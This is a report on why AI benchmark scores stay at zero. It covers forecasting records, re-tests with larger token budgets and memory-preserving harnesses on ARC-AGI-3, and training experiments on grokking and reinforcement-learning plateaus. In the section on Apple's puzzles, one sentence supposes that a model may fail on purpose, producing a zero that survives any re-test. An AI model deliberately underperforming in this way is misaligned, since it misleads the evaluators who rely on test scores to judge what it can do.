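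| ProgramBench, complete solutions | May 2026 | Nine models, one round | Too new |
| Multi-step SWE, 38 tasks | November 2026 | Nine models, one round | Too new |
| GDPx, finance and law | November 2026 | Nearly all models, one round | Too new |

Four of the five records that meet the rule have ended, but that fraction ignores how long each one lasted. Together, the five add up to roughly 60 years of failure, or one ending every 15 years. Without Go, there are three endings in about 13 years, or about one every four years. A single old case changes the estimate more than threefold, so the count cannot support a precise forecast.

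### Three biases in the count

Scores on Humanity's Last Exam started near zero because it kept only questions that models had failed. ZeroBench, a set of 100 difficult questions about images, also used questions that leading models could not answer. When it was published in February 2025, all 20 models tested scored 0%, though the best model scored about 24% on easier questions taken from the same problems.

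For such a benchmark, failures should be counted from the first generation of models that wasn't used to select the questions. Counted this way, Humanity's Last Exam has little record of flat scores. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.5% in November 2025, ten months after the exam came out.

Selecting questions that every leading model fails will usually produce zeros, but a looser filter need not. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) also kept questions that models had failed, but these were simple ones, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. A starting question qualified if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries each. If each of the 20 tries had a 5% chance of error, a question would qualify 64% of the time. The best five models scored 96% to 98% on the finished exam.

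Publicity also biases the count. Go, *Montezuma's Revenge* and the Minecraft diamond are well known partly because AI succeeded at them. It rarely makes news when a new model fails a benchmark that earlier models also failed. Suppose 12 of 20 flat records have ended, and a researcher would hear of 90% of those but only 40% of the ones still standing. The researcher would find about 11 ended records and 3 standing ones, and conclude that 77% of flat records have ended, when the true share is 60%. Some failures do attract attention, though. Kelly and colleagues began their project by collecting widely shared social-media posts about new models' elementary mistakes.

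The third bias arises when people stop running a benchmark that nobody has solved. In 2023 Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* mentioned laundry folding and the game Angry Birds as tasks that AI had still not mastered. If nobody tests a current system on Angry Birds, the record of failure will stand even if the system could master the game. Counting an abandoned benchmark as a standing record therefore makes failure look too durable, although success looks too common if such benchmarks are left out.

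Medical researchers face the same problem when patients leave a trial early. They usually count each patient up to the last examination and assume nothing about what happened afterwards. A record of AI failure should likewise end at the last test, so NetHack's runs to July 2026 and ProgramBench's only to May, even if nobody tests another model for a long time.

### How forecasters have done

The count is small and biased, so it would help to know whether expert forecasters can do better. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

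Todd, a writer on AI, also scored his own forecasts, which he made in August 2025 for a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The panel has more than 330 specialists and 60 superforecasters, according to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Todd expected a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel expected. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but models had already reached 53% by the end of 2025.

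Earlier forecasts for benchmarks were often too low as well. *AI forecasting one year in*, from 2022, reports that professional forecasters expected models to score 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, by June of that year. The best model scored about 50%. When MATH came out, at least one person told its makers that it was pointless because it was so far beyond the systems of the time. An analysis for Open Philanthropy found that forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus also underestimated progress on benchmarks.

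Other groups made more accurate forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people who predicted end-of-2025 scores on five benchmarks. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were 20 points too low on the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench and 7 points too high on the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Verified. These forecasters were unusually bullish, with half expecting machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Over a longer period, experts' 2016 predictions for 32 AI milestones were about right overall, according to Asterisk's article.

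Forecasters also tend to be overconfident. In Carlini's *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, readers gave ranges that they were 90% confident would contain the answer. On one question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that no answer could fall inside more than half of them.

### From low scores to zeros

These errors are only indirect evidence about flat records, because nearly all the benchmarks in these studies already had scores above zero when people made their forecasts. A forecaster with a few positive scores can extend a trend. Todd says he did this wrongly because he didn't see that a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. The two steps are also roughly equal on the S-shaped curve from the first section. With α = 1, the first requires latent ability to grow by 0.71 and the second by 0.81, while a rise from 10% to 12% requires only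 0.20.

This correction is useful at 2% but not at zero, because a model that fails all 100 attempts might have a success rate of 3% or of 0.0003%. On the same curve, those two rates are about 9 units apart. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose by about 1.5 units per release in the summer of 2026. At that pace, 9 units would take about six releases, so a forecaster who knew exactly how fast ability was growing could still be wrong by that many.

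The best recent test of forecasts about a task still at zero comes from mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median estimate was that AI would not solve a major open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. A mathematics institute selected those problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for each. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved the one about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had given only a 7% chance of such a success by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need new insights.

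That error was larger than the errors on any benchmark with positive scores, but it is a single case, and people are discussing it because the record ended. Forecasters have also expected success far too early on tasks that no system had yet done. In 1958 the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997, almost 30 years after their deadline. Recent forecasts have tended to underestimate progress, so a flat record may end earlier than expected, but the chess prediction suggests that it may also end much later.

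## Testing the same models again under different conditions

Testers can learn more about a zero score without waiting for the next model by running the same model again under different conditions, such as more attempts or better memory. If the score rises, the original conditions were keeping it at zero. If it stays at zero, the case for a barrier is stronger, but only for the conditions the testers tried.

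### Larger budgets and repeated answers

In June 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published a broad study of this kind, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). The study covered 12 language models and seven benchmarks, though only two models attempted all seven. The main experiment ran three successive releases each from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks. Each model attempted every task ten times, five with feedback and five without. For the other two benchmarks, which cover hacking, the institute reused its earlier tests, with five runs per task and feedback throughout.

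The researchers made three changes to normal practice. First, they raised the token budget to between 5 and 30 million for runs in the main experiment and to 50 or 100 million for hacking runs, which they describe as one to three orders of magnitude above the usual defaults. Second, when the record of a run grew too long, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary, a method called compaction. Third, the model could submit up to 999 answers. After each one, it received either feedback on whether the answer was right or, in runs without feedback, only confirmation that the answer had been saved.

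The table compares scores at the usual budget with scores at the largest one. Where published budgets vary, it uses the most generous.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
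| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

For the two large gains, the variation between models was almost as large as the gains themselves. The FrontierMath figure also comes from only 12 problems, so 11.7 points is less than one and a half problems. The two software benchmarks had little room to gain because some published tests of them already allow very long runs. HealthBench had plenty of room, but its scores barely changed even with a budget more than 600 times the usual one.

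Feedback helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, where scores rose by 25 points between the first answer and the best one when the model was told which answers were wrong, and by 9 points when it was not. A run counted as a success if any of its answers was right, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. This scoring is generous because a user without an answer key would not know which answer to keep. Success rates fell on most benchmarks when the researchers counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback.

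### What a level curve can mean

McFadyen and colleagues also plotted each model's score against the number of tokens it used. They called a curve level if, at the largest budget, the score was rising by less than one percentage point for each tenfold increase in tokens.

On Terminal-Bench, all six models were still improving at 10 million tokens, and on a set of 71 hacking puzzles, all ten models were still improving at 50 million. On HealthBench, every model's score levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off earlier, while most of the later ones kept improving.

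A level curve may reflect a real limit in the model, but McFadyen and colleagues warn that a test's set-up can produce the same shape through time limits, caps on the number of turns, poor handling of long histories or too few chances to revise an answer. They therefore treat their own level curves as results for their set-up that might not hold with different tools or software.

One of the test's rules shows how this could happen. To stop models from repeating themselves, the test ended a run when another model judged three or more submissions in a row to be equivalent. About 86% of the FrontierMath runs that failed despite feedback ended this way, and only 14% used up their tokens. The models in the runs ended by this rule may have had no other ideas, or they may have needed a few more tries to find one.

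A tester who tries only one way of using a large token budget can miss what a model can do. On HealthBench, scores stayed nearly level as runs got longer. But when the researchers divided the same total budget among ten separate runs and counted a success in any of them, the success rate rose from 50% to 78%, with success defined as beating the median score. Part of that rise comes from taking the best of ten. On FrontierMath, the three newest models scored lower with the budget divided this way than with one long run.

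### Why a fixed budget can hide recent progress

Suppose an older model scores 10% with one million tokens and 12% with ten million, while a newer one scores 15% and 40%. The measured progress is 5 percentage points at one million tokens and 28 at ten million.

On FrontierMath, Terminal-Bench and the hacking puzzles, McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models' scores tended to rise faster as the budget grew. On Humanity's Last Exam, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench the pattern was weak or absent. Most of the newer models' advantage came from solving tasks that older models could not, and from solving them more consistently. Savings in tokens were less consistent.

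The first of these gains is the most relevant to persistent zero scores, because it concerns tasks that go from unsolved to solved. The researchers counted a task as within a model's reach only if the model solved it in at least two of its runs, so a single lucky success did not count. Newer models had more tasks within reach on all six benchmarks in this analysis. On three of them, the gains were concentrated on the harder tasks. If testers give every generation the same small budget, a task can stay at zero even as newer models become able to solve it in a longer run.

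Some progress is still visible with a small token budget, because newer models also tended to start succeeding with fewer tokens. This trend was fairly weak and rests mostly on six models.

Readers of published scores often cannot tell whether the budget was adequate. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 published sources of scores on these benchmarks. Of these, 42 gave no token limit, and 28 did not disclose how many answers a model could submit in a run. The researchers recommend reporting scores over a range of budgets and comparing generations at the same budgets.

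### Memory between moves

In the official ARC-AGI-3 harness, GPT-5.6 Sol kept losing what it had worked out, so extra tokens were of limited use. OpenAI therefore ran the model again on the public games in July 2026 with two settings changed.

The first setting kept the model's private reasoning in its history. In the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol had access to its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves. With its reasoning retained, it spent less time reasoning before each move and followed more coherent strategies.

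The second setting was compaction, which summarised the oldest messages. The official harness simply discarded them once the history passed 175,000 characters.

Together, the two settings raised the model's score from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it wrote about a sixth as many tokens. In one game, no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six with these settings and no change to the model itself.

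OpenAI had an interest in a higher score and used only the public games. ARC Prize later got a similar result on hidden games. In September 2026, it reported that GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter, a harness that preserves the model's private reasoning and uses compaction.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
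|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

At low effort, changing the harness raised the same model's score from 17.5% to 98.0%. Effort made a large difference when the model had only its own notes, but almost none when it could keep its reasoning. ARC Prize uses a single run for each score, so low effort doing worse than none may be partly chance. The 99.9% run also cost less than the 62.7% run, at about $19,000 compared with about $26,000.

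These models were already scoring well above zero. OpenAI's post includes no matching re-run of GPT-5.5, which had scored 0.43%, but the S-shaped curve from the first section allows a rough estimate. On that curve, the two settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's latent ability by 1.4 units, about as much as one new release that summer. The same shift would have lifted GPT-5.5 only to 1.7%. Changing the harness raised Astra's latent ability by 3.7 units at maximum effort, which would have lifted GPT-5.5 to about 15%. So the harness may have accounted for much of the flat record on ARC-AGI-3, or for very little of it.

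### Eight thousand programs for each puzzle

An earlier re-test on ARC-AGI-1 changed far more than two settings. GPT-4o scored 9% on the public puzzles when it had to answer directly. *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (Greenblatt, June 2024) reported that the same model scored about 50% on 100 of those puzzles.

Greenblatt had GPT-4o write about 5,000 short programs for each puzzle and ran them on the example grids. He then took the 12 most promising programs, showed GPT-4o what each had produced, and collected about 3,000 attempted corrections. The final answers came from a majority vote among the programs that reproduced every example. He allowed three guesses per puzzle, but the score was still 48% with the benchmark's usual two. With only 100 puzzles, the standard error was 5 points.

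His figures show where the gain came from:

| Method | Programs per puzzle | Score |
|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 1,024 | 25% |
| Best prompt, with clearer descriptions of the grids | 1,024 | 30% |
| Best prompt | 2,048 | 34% |
| Four prompts combined | about 5,000 | 37% |
| Four prompts combined, plus corrections | about 8,000 | 50% |

Each doubling of the number of programs added about 3 points. Greenblatt estimated that, at that rate, the best prompt would have needed 100,000 programs per puzzle to reach 50% without corrections, and the first prompt 1.5 million. Extending the trend down to a single program gives a score of roughly zero. The trend cannot stay linear at both extremes, but it suggests that a tester who sampled one program per puzzle could have recorded a score close to zero from a model that others could get to 50%.

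This kind of search makes thousands of attempts, which are much less useful if nobody can easily check the answers. The example grids provided a check, since a program that reproduces all of them is probably right. ARC Prize expects accuracy to keep rising with the logarithm of computing power as long as the search has such a check.

Some of GPT-4o's remaining failures came mostly from poor vision rather than poor reasoning. It could not reliably read the colours of cells in images of grids larger than 12 by 12. Greenblatt also gave it the grids as text, but still considered its vision an especially large weakness.

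### Does the software or the model earn the score?

Greenblatt spent about six days on his method, wrote worked examples by hand and chose how to present the grids. A critic can reasonably attribute some of the 50% score to his work rather than to the model.

ARC Prize originally kept custom harnesses off the official ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard because, according to The Decoder, it wanted to measure the intelligence of the model, not that of the people who build a system for a particular task. Tests with Duke University supported the policy. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a hand-made harness, and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

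That is good evidence that software built for one game can include that game's solution. The objection is much weaker against retained reasoning and compaction, which contain no information about any game. They also helped GPT-6 Astra on games that its developers had not seen.

ARC Prize now reports scores from both harnesses because, according to its testing policy, they measure different things. The Standard harness shows how models from different companies compare under the same minimal conditions. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions, deciding for itself what to write down. The Provider Adapter shows how well a model does with the memory features its developer designed for it.

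The Standard harness allows a fair comparison between models, but it is a harsh test of any one of them. Human testers could remember their plans from one move to the next without writing them down. OpenAI also trains its models with their reasoning retained, so the Standard harness removes something they normally rely on. A low score under this harness may reflect poor note-taking as well as poor understanding of the games. ARC Prize could answer that note-taking is part of the ability it wants to measure.

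A zero in the Standard harness is evidence about what a model can do with only its own notes. It is weaker evidence about what the same model can do when its reasoning is retained, and weaker still when it can write and run programs. ARC Prize also tested Astra in the PRO-LONG harness, where Astra built maze solvers and other tools for individual games. ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, partly because its human testers could not run code.

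A more elaborate software set-up can make a model do worse. On the Tower of Hanoi, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had two copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro share a memory and take turns proposing the next few moves. The pair began to struggle at four disks, while a single copy working in short steps began to struggle at about eight. In most trials the two copies made no illegal moves but went back and forth without finishing. A tester who tried only the two-copy set-up would have underestimated the model.

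### Items that nobody could pass

Apple's river crossings with six or more pairs and a boat for three have no solution, so no harness can help a model solve them. Lawsen cites Efimova's *River Crossing Problems* (2018) for the proof. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues give the general rule that a boat for two can take at most three pairs across, a boat for three can take at most five, and a boat for four or more can take any number.

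A tester can confirm the smallest impossible case with a short program that follows every legal crossing from the starting position and finds that none leads to the goal. The six actors, six agents and boat are each on one of two banks, so there are at most 2¹³ = 8,192 arrangements to check. Lawsen recommends checking that puzzles can be solved before scoring any model on them.

The failures at three pairs remain after the impossible cases are removed. Shojaee and colleagues at Apple had tested three pairs with a two-person boat, but Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with two-person boats when Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested it. These failures were therefore probably a weakness of the models Apple chose, not of reasoning models in general.

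An item can also be faulty because its instructions don't match its scoring. In Blocks World, another of Apple's puzzles, a model must rearrange stacks of blocks. The instructions were to use the fewest moves, but the checking program accepted any valid sequence. A valid sequence is easy to find, but there is no known fast method for finding the shortest one in large cases. Lawsen points out that a model following the instructions would have been working on a much harder problem than the one Apple scored.

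Scoring programs can fail too. McFadyen and colleagues left out 3 of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks because the scorer did not reliably produce a result.

### Zeros that stayed

Apple's researchers still got some zeros when they changed the conditions. They gave the models the full procedure for the Tower of Hanoi, so the models only had to carry it out, but accuracy still fell to zero at about the same number of disks. The same thing happened with Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle in which red and blue pieces must swap sides. Evidently, the models' main problem was something other than not knowing the method.

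Shojaee and colleagues also removed the randomness from DeepSeek-R1's word choice to test whether unlucky choices in long answers explained the collapse. They conclude that bad luck was not the cause, because the model still collapsed on every puzzle. But the setting changed the difficulty at which the zeros began. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18% of eight-disk Hanoi puzzles with randomness and none without it. In Blocks World, it collapsed at 30 blocks with randomness and at 4 without it. A tester who only ran the model without randomness would have reported a real collapse, but at a difficulty far below what the model could handle.

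A model may also fail on purpose, and a zero produced in that way could survive any of these changes.

The Tower of Hanoi collapse is harder to attribute to the test than most of the other zeros, at least when models had to list the moves themselves. It is still unclear whether further training would have removed it, because every re-test used the models as their developers released them.

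## Training experiments on long plateaus

Researchers can train their own small networks to find out whether more training would end a series of zero scores. They can repeat the training many times, change one condition at a time, and examine the network's internals while its score is flat.

### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to fill gaps in an arithmetic table. Their best-known run used division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around at 97 as hours do at 12. The network trained on half of the table's equations and had to complete the other half. Each number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so the network could learn what a symbol stood for only from the equations that contained it.

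After fewer than 1,000 training steps, the network answered nearly all its training equations correctly. On equations it had not seen, its accuracy stayed close to chance (about 1%) for roughly 100,000 steps and became near-perfect only after almost a million. Power and colleagues call such a late jump grokking.

The length of the plateau depended heavily on the amount of training data. Another operation combines rearrangements of five objects. When the network trained on only 25–30% of that operation's table, it needed 40–50% more steps for each additional percentage point withheld. If that rate held for five points, the plateau would become five to eight times as long.

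In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what happens during the plateau. They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon memorised those but did badly on the rest until about epoch 10,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Its accuracy on the rest then rose to nearly 100%.

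The finished network had learned to treat addition as rotation around a circle. To add a and b, it computes

cos(w(a + b − c))

for every possible answer c, where w is a multiple of 2π/113. This value is largest when c is the correct sum. The network adds up such waves at five different frequencies, which reinforce one another at the correct answer and partly cancel elsewhere.

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the five frequencies, they checked how far earlier versions of the network had learned the method. They used two measures based on loss, which is low when a network gives the right answer a high probability. For the first, they kept only the part of the output that used the five frequencies and measured how well it predicted the sums. For the second, they removed that part and measured how much worse the network did on its training sums. Both measures began to show the method at about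 epoch 1,400, while accuracy on unseen sums was still flat.

The network had largely learned the circular method by epoch 9,400. Over the next 4,600 epochs it lost its memorised answers, and its accuracy on unseen sums jumped. Training continually pushed the network's parameters towards zero, which favoured the circular method because it needed smaller parameters than memorisation did.

Latent ability had therefore been rising for about 8,000 epochs while the score stayed flat. But Nanda and colleagues could define their measures only because they had already reverse-engineered the trained network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of AI models, describes this order as usual. Nanda and colleagues also say that their measures could not have predicted when the score would jump.

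### Three hidden bits

In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) studied a task that gives no credit for getting close. The network sees a string of, say, 50 random bits and must decide whether the number of ones in three particular positions is odd or even. It isn't told which three positions matter, and there are 19,600 possible combinations. A network that has found two of the three still does no better than chance.

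Many kinds of network learned the task anyway. Barak and colleagues tried 15 designs on strings of 10 to 30 bits, with two to four positions that mattered. For every combination, they found a learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) at which at least 5 of 25 runs succeeded within 100,000 steps. In most designs, accuracy stayed near 50% for a long time and then rose quickly to 100%.

The network might have searched at random until it hit on the right positions, or it might have approached them gradually. These are the steady-chance and rising-ability hypotheses from the second section, and here the researchers could repeat the run often enough to tell them apart. If the chance of success were the same at every step, some runs would succeed almost at once. Barak and colleagues saw no early successes in a million runs. Runs that began with the same parameters also tended to finish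 at similar times, even when they trained on different examples.

Barak and colleagues found gradual progress in the parameters. The largest distance any parameter had moved from its starting value grew throughout the plateau. For a simplified network, they also proved that the error rate is at least 49% for nearly all the training time before success, although the network moves towards the solution throughout.

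An observer of commercial language models has one series of releases and cannot repeat it. A late first success in that series would fit either hypothesis.

### Whether the jumps come from the scoring

In 2022 Wei and colleagues used the term "emergent abilities" for skills that are absent in smaller language models and appear in larger ones. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives one of their examples, a modular arithmetic task on which accuracy began to rise only in models trained with more than about 10²² calculations.

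Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that strict scoring can make steady improvement look like a jump. Suppose a model must produce a five-digit answer and gets credit only if every digit is right. If its accuracy on each digit doubles from 40% to 80%, its score rises from about 1% to 33%.

Some jumps remain even with a better score. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, conclude from earlier research that well-chosen scores reduce irregularities but do not eliminate them, and cite a finding that as few as 39% of tasks improve reliably with scale. Grokking and the hidden-bits task are clear examples of these remaining jumps. Loss on unseen examples improves as a model puts more probability on the right answer, yet it also plateaued and then fell suddenly.

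Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, found a similar jump in Pythia, a family of small public language models whose developers saved copies during training. The test was whether a model could continue a random sequence it had already seen once. On a continuous scale, the benefit of having seen the sequence was 0.02 after about 1.1 billion tokens of training and 9.7 in the next saved copy, after about 2.1 billion. The benefit could have risen gradually between the two copies, but a forecaster with only the first would have had almost nothing to extrapolate from.

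According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers still disagree about how unpredictable these jumps are and cannot yet tell whether new methods will make them easier to forecast.

### How a zero can stop a model from learning

In all these experiments, the training data included the correct answers, so a network could learn from a problem it had got wrong. Reasoning models often train instead through reinforcement learning with pass-or-fail rewards, in which a model writes several answers to a problem, a program marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the right ones more likely. If every answer is wrong, the model has nothing to learn from, so a score of zero can itself prevent improvement. The program that never reached the first key in *Montezuma's Revenge* also had no success to learn from.

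GRPO, a widely used version of this training, takes each answer's reward, subtracts the average reward of its group of answers, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. In a group of 16 with one success, the success gets a value of about +3.9 and each failure about −0.26. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the average, and the group does nothing to improve the model.

The formula from the first section, pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k, gives the chance that a group of k attempts contains at least one success. With a success rate p of 0.0001 and groups of 16, that chance is 1 − 0.9999^16 = 0.0016, or about one group in 600. If each training step covers 48 such problems, a success would appear about once every 13 steps. With p = 0.000001, it would appear about once every 1,300 steps.

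A model with either success rate would almost certainly score zero on a benchmark of 100 such problems, but one with the higher rate would succeed a hundred times as often in training. A new generation can therefore be much easier to train on a task than the last one, even though both scored zero on it.

### Whether such training goes beyond the starting model

Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that this kind of training mostly makes a model more reliable at what it could already do. According to Strozzi's summary of their results in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026), the trained models did better than the originals with one attempt per problem, but worse when both had many attempts.

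A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose that, out of 100 problems, a model has a 5% success rate on each of 70 and never solves the other 30. Training raises its success rate to 50% on 60 of the 70 but cuts it to zero on the remaining 10. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 30 problems on average and the original solves 3.5. With 64 attempts per problem, the original solves about 67 and the trained model solves 60.

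Strozzi found almost exactly this pattern in a related form of training. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters wrote short programs to transform text, working from two examples of each transformation. It then trained on the programs that an exact checker had confirmed. After two rounds, its score with eight attempts had risen from 46% to 53%, but with 64 attempts it scored 61.5%, below the original model's 68%. The original also scored higher at 64 attempts in all four repetitions of the training, on both an easier and a harder set of tasks.

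For some types of task, the evidence of new abilities was weak because the model's starting score of zero was based on only three to five tasks. When Strozzi tested the starting model on a larger sample of the same types, it solved 5–38% of the tasks. A model that can solve a tenth of such tasks would fail every task in a random sample of five 59% of the time. Strozzi argues that a rise from zero is evidence of a new ability only if the starting zero holds up in a large sample.

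In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) started with a model whose zero score was more convincing. They adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 puzzle game about sorting robots by the coloured tape they carry, and invented a programming language for its solutions so that no model could have seen them before. In one family of puzzles, the program must accept only tapes that contain a given sequence of colours. The model, the same Qwen model that Strozzi later used, failed these puzzles even with 128 attempts at each. If that covers all 100 test puzzles, the model failed 12,800 times, and by the rule of three its average success rate was below about 0.02%.

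Training with pass-or-fail rewards made no progress. Sun and colleagues then rewarded the model for the share of test cases each program passed. This helped at first, but the improvement levelled off after about 100 steps, with fewer than one program in 10,000 fully correct. When they switched a model that had started with this partial credit back to pass-or-fail rewards, its success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps. The rate then rose sharply, and by the end the model solved nearly all the test puzzles.

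Sun and colleagues also trained a model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. After training on separate skills, it solved 60–70% of problems that combined them in new ways, compared with almost none before, so it had learned more than a fixed set of answers. It still scored near zero on problems that needed a different kind of solution.

The two experiments conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Strozzi's model learned only from programs that already worked, and Strozzi acknowledges that this method cannot take a model beyond what it can already do. Sun and colleagues added information about programs that nearly worked. Strozzi also describes ProRL, a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues in which a model trained for much longer on varied tasks solved problems that the starting model had failed in every attempt.

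Sun and colleagues cannot rule out that the original model would have solved a puzzle once in a million attempts. This hardly matters for a benchmark, because the model's score would rise from zero to nearly 100% in either case. Their experiment refutes the view that a model that fails a task 128 times in a row cannot learn it. This model failed to learn from pass-or-fail rewards alone but succeeded with a different training method.

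### Plateaus that did not end

Plateaus that ended are useful for forecasting only if something distinguishes them from plateaus that did not. In the experiments by Power and colleagues, success on the training examples did not distinguish them. For the operation x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network memorised its training equations but did not learn to fill in the rest within 100,000 steps, even when trained on 95% of the table. A researcher who looked only at accuracy on the training equations and on the rest would have seen the same pattern as before a grokking jump.

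Even this failure may not be permanent, because Power and colleagues did not train on the harder operation for as long as they trained on division. The division run took almost a million steps, though they had deliberately left out the usual penalty on large parameters to show how late a jump can come.

Barak and colleagues compared networks learning the hidden-bits task with networks training on noise, which had no pattern to find. Accuracy was flat in both cases, but their parameters moved differently.

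Howe tested such signals more thoroughly by building plateaus that could not end. The ability was again copying from earlier in a text, which a transformer does by finding where the current token appeared before and repeating what came next. To learn this, it first develops a component that looks back one token. Howe trained 30 small networks that differed only in their random starting points and sampling. The component appeared a median of 975 steps before the ability did, and networks that developed it early almost always learned to copy early.

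Another 15 networks could not learn to copy, because their training text contained no repetition or because they had too few layers. The warning component did not appear in any of them. Howe then changed the artificial language so that looking back one token was useful in itself, and the component appeared in all ten networks that could not learn to copy. These false alarms disappeared when Howe counted a warning only if the network's output also showed the first signs of copying.

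The best warning signal Howe found also came late. Across 80 runs with various settings, it typically appeared 84% of the way through the time the network took to learn the ability.

For two families of Manufactoria puzzles, a few complete successes were a better sign that the model would later learn the task than a rise in partial credit. On the harder family, the share of test cases that programs passed rose and then levelled off, as it had on the family the model later learned, but no program was ever fully correct and the score stayed at zero.

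Practice on other puzzles helped only if they called for a similar method. Before the model tried to find colour sequences, Sun and colleagues trained it on one of two sets of intermediate puzzles of similar difficulty. The model learned the target puzzles after practising matching patterns of colours, but made little progress after practising comparing numbers, with the colours treated as binary digits.

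Even a few complete successes did not guarantee learning. Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, followed mathematics problems that a model solved less than 10% of the time before training. They trained each of three models three times:

| Model | Learned | Still below 10% despite some successes | No successes in at least one run |
|---|---|---|---|
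| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 25.6% | 30.2% | 23.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.6% | 21.9% | 37.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 14.2% | 16.7% | 47.2% |

(The rows do not add up to 100% because a problem had to behave the same way in all three runs to count in either of the first two columns.)

Chen and colleagues tried three changes to improve results on the problems in the middle column. They made sure that each group of eight answers contained exactly one success, reusing old successes where necessary. They also tried groups of 64 and training on correct solutions from another source. None of these changes closed the gap.

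Their best explanation is that the model often reached the right answer by bad reasoning. In one case, it was asked for the volume of a solid, calculated the area of an irrelevant square, multiplied it by an unjustified fraction and got the right number. Rewarding such an answer teaches the model little that it can use on other problems. With longer training, the success rate on some of these problems jumped while accuracy on separate test problems fell. That looks like memorisation, so a sudden rise late in training does not always indicate a general ability.

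An additional stage of training before reinforcement learning may help models learn difficult problems. Chen and colleagues found that, in models given this extra stage, the adjustments needed for difficult problems were more similar to those needed for other problems. They did not test whether these models could then learn the difficult problems.

### From small networks to the largest models

Power and colleagues trained a network with about 400,000 parameters, and the experiments by Strozzi and by Sun and colleagues used a Qwen model with 4 billion. These experiments show that a model can improve steadily while its score stays flat and that some plateaus end suddenly, but they cannot show how often either happens in the largest commercial models.

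A plateau occurs within one training run, in which the network, data and method usually stay the same, whereas successive model generations come from separate runs, often with new data and methods. If two generations both score zero, the second may be no closer to solving the task than the first, or its training may have stopped just before a jump in score. A longer run of the same kind could distinguish these cases, but outsiders rarely see one.

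According to Howe, a developer trying to forecast an ability in a large model would have to know which component forms first, but nobody knows that for most abilities of concern. The developer would also need comparison runs in which the ability cannot develop, but large developers usually train each model only once. And it would have to recalibrate the forecast whenever a change in training sped up or slowed down learning.

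Small networks can also fail because of poor training settings, which matter less at larger sizes. Lourie and colleagues trained models with 4 million to 268 million parameters under many combinations of settings, such as the learning rate. They could not see a reliable relationship between size and loss with only 16 combinations per size, but could estimate one accurately with 256. For the smallest models, about 8% of the combinations came close to the best result, compared with 28% at 134 million parameters. A small network that keeps scoring zero may therefore have poor settings, and researchers who tried only a few could mistake that for a capability barrier.

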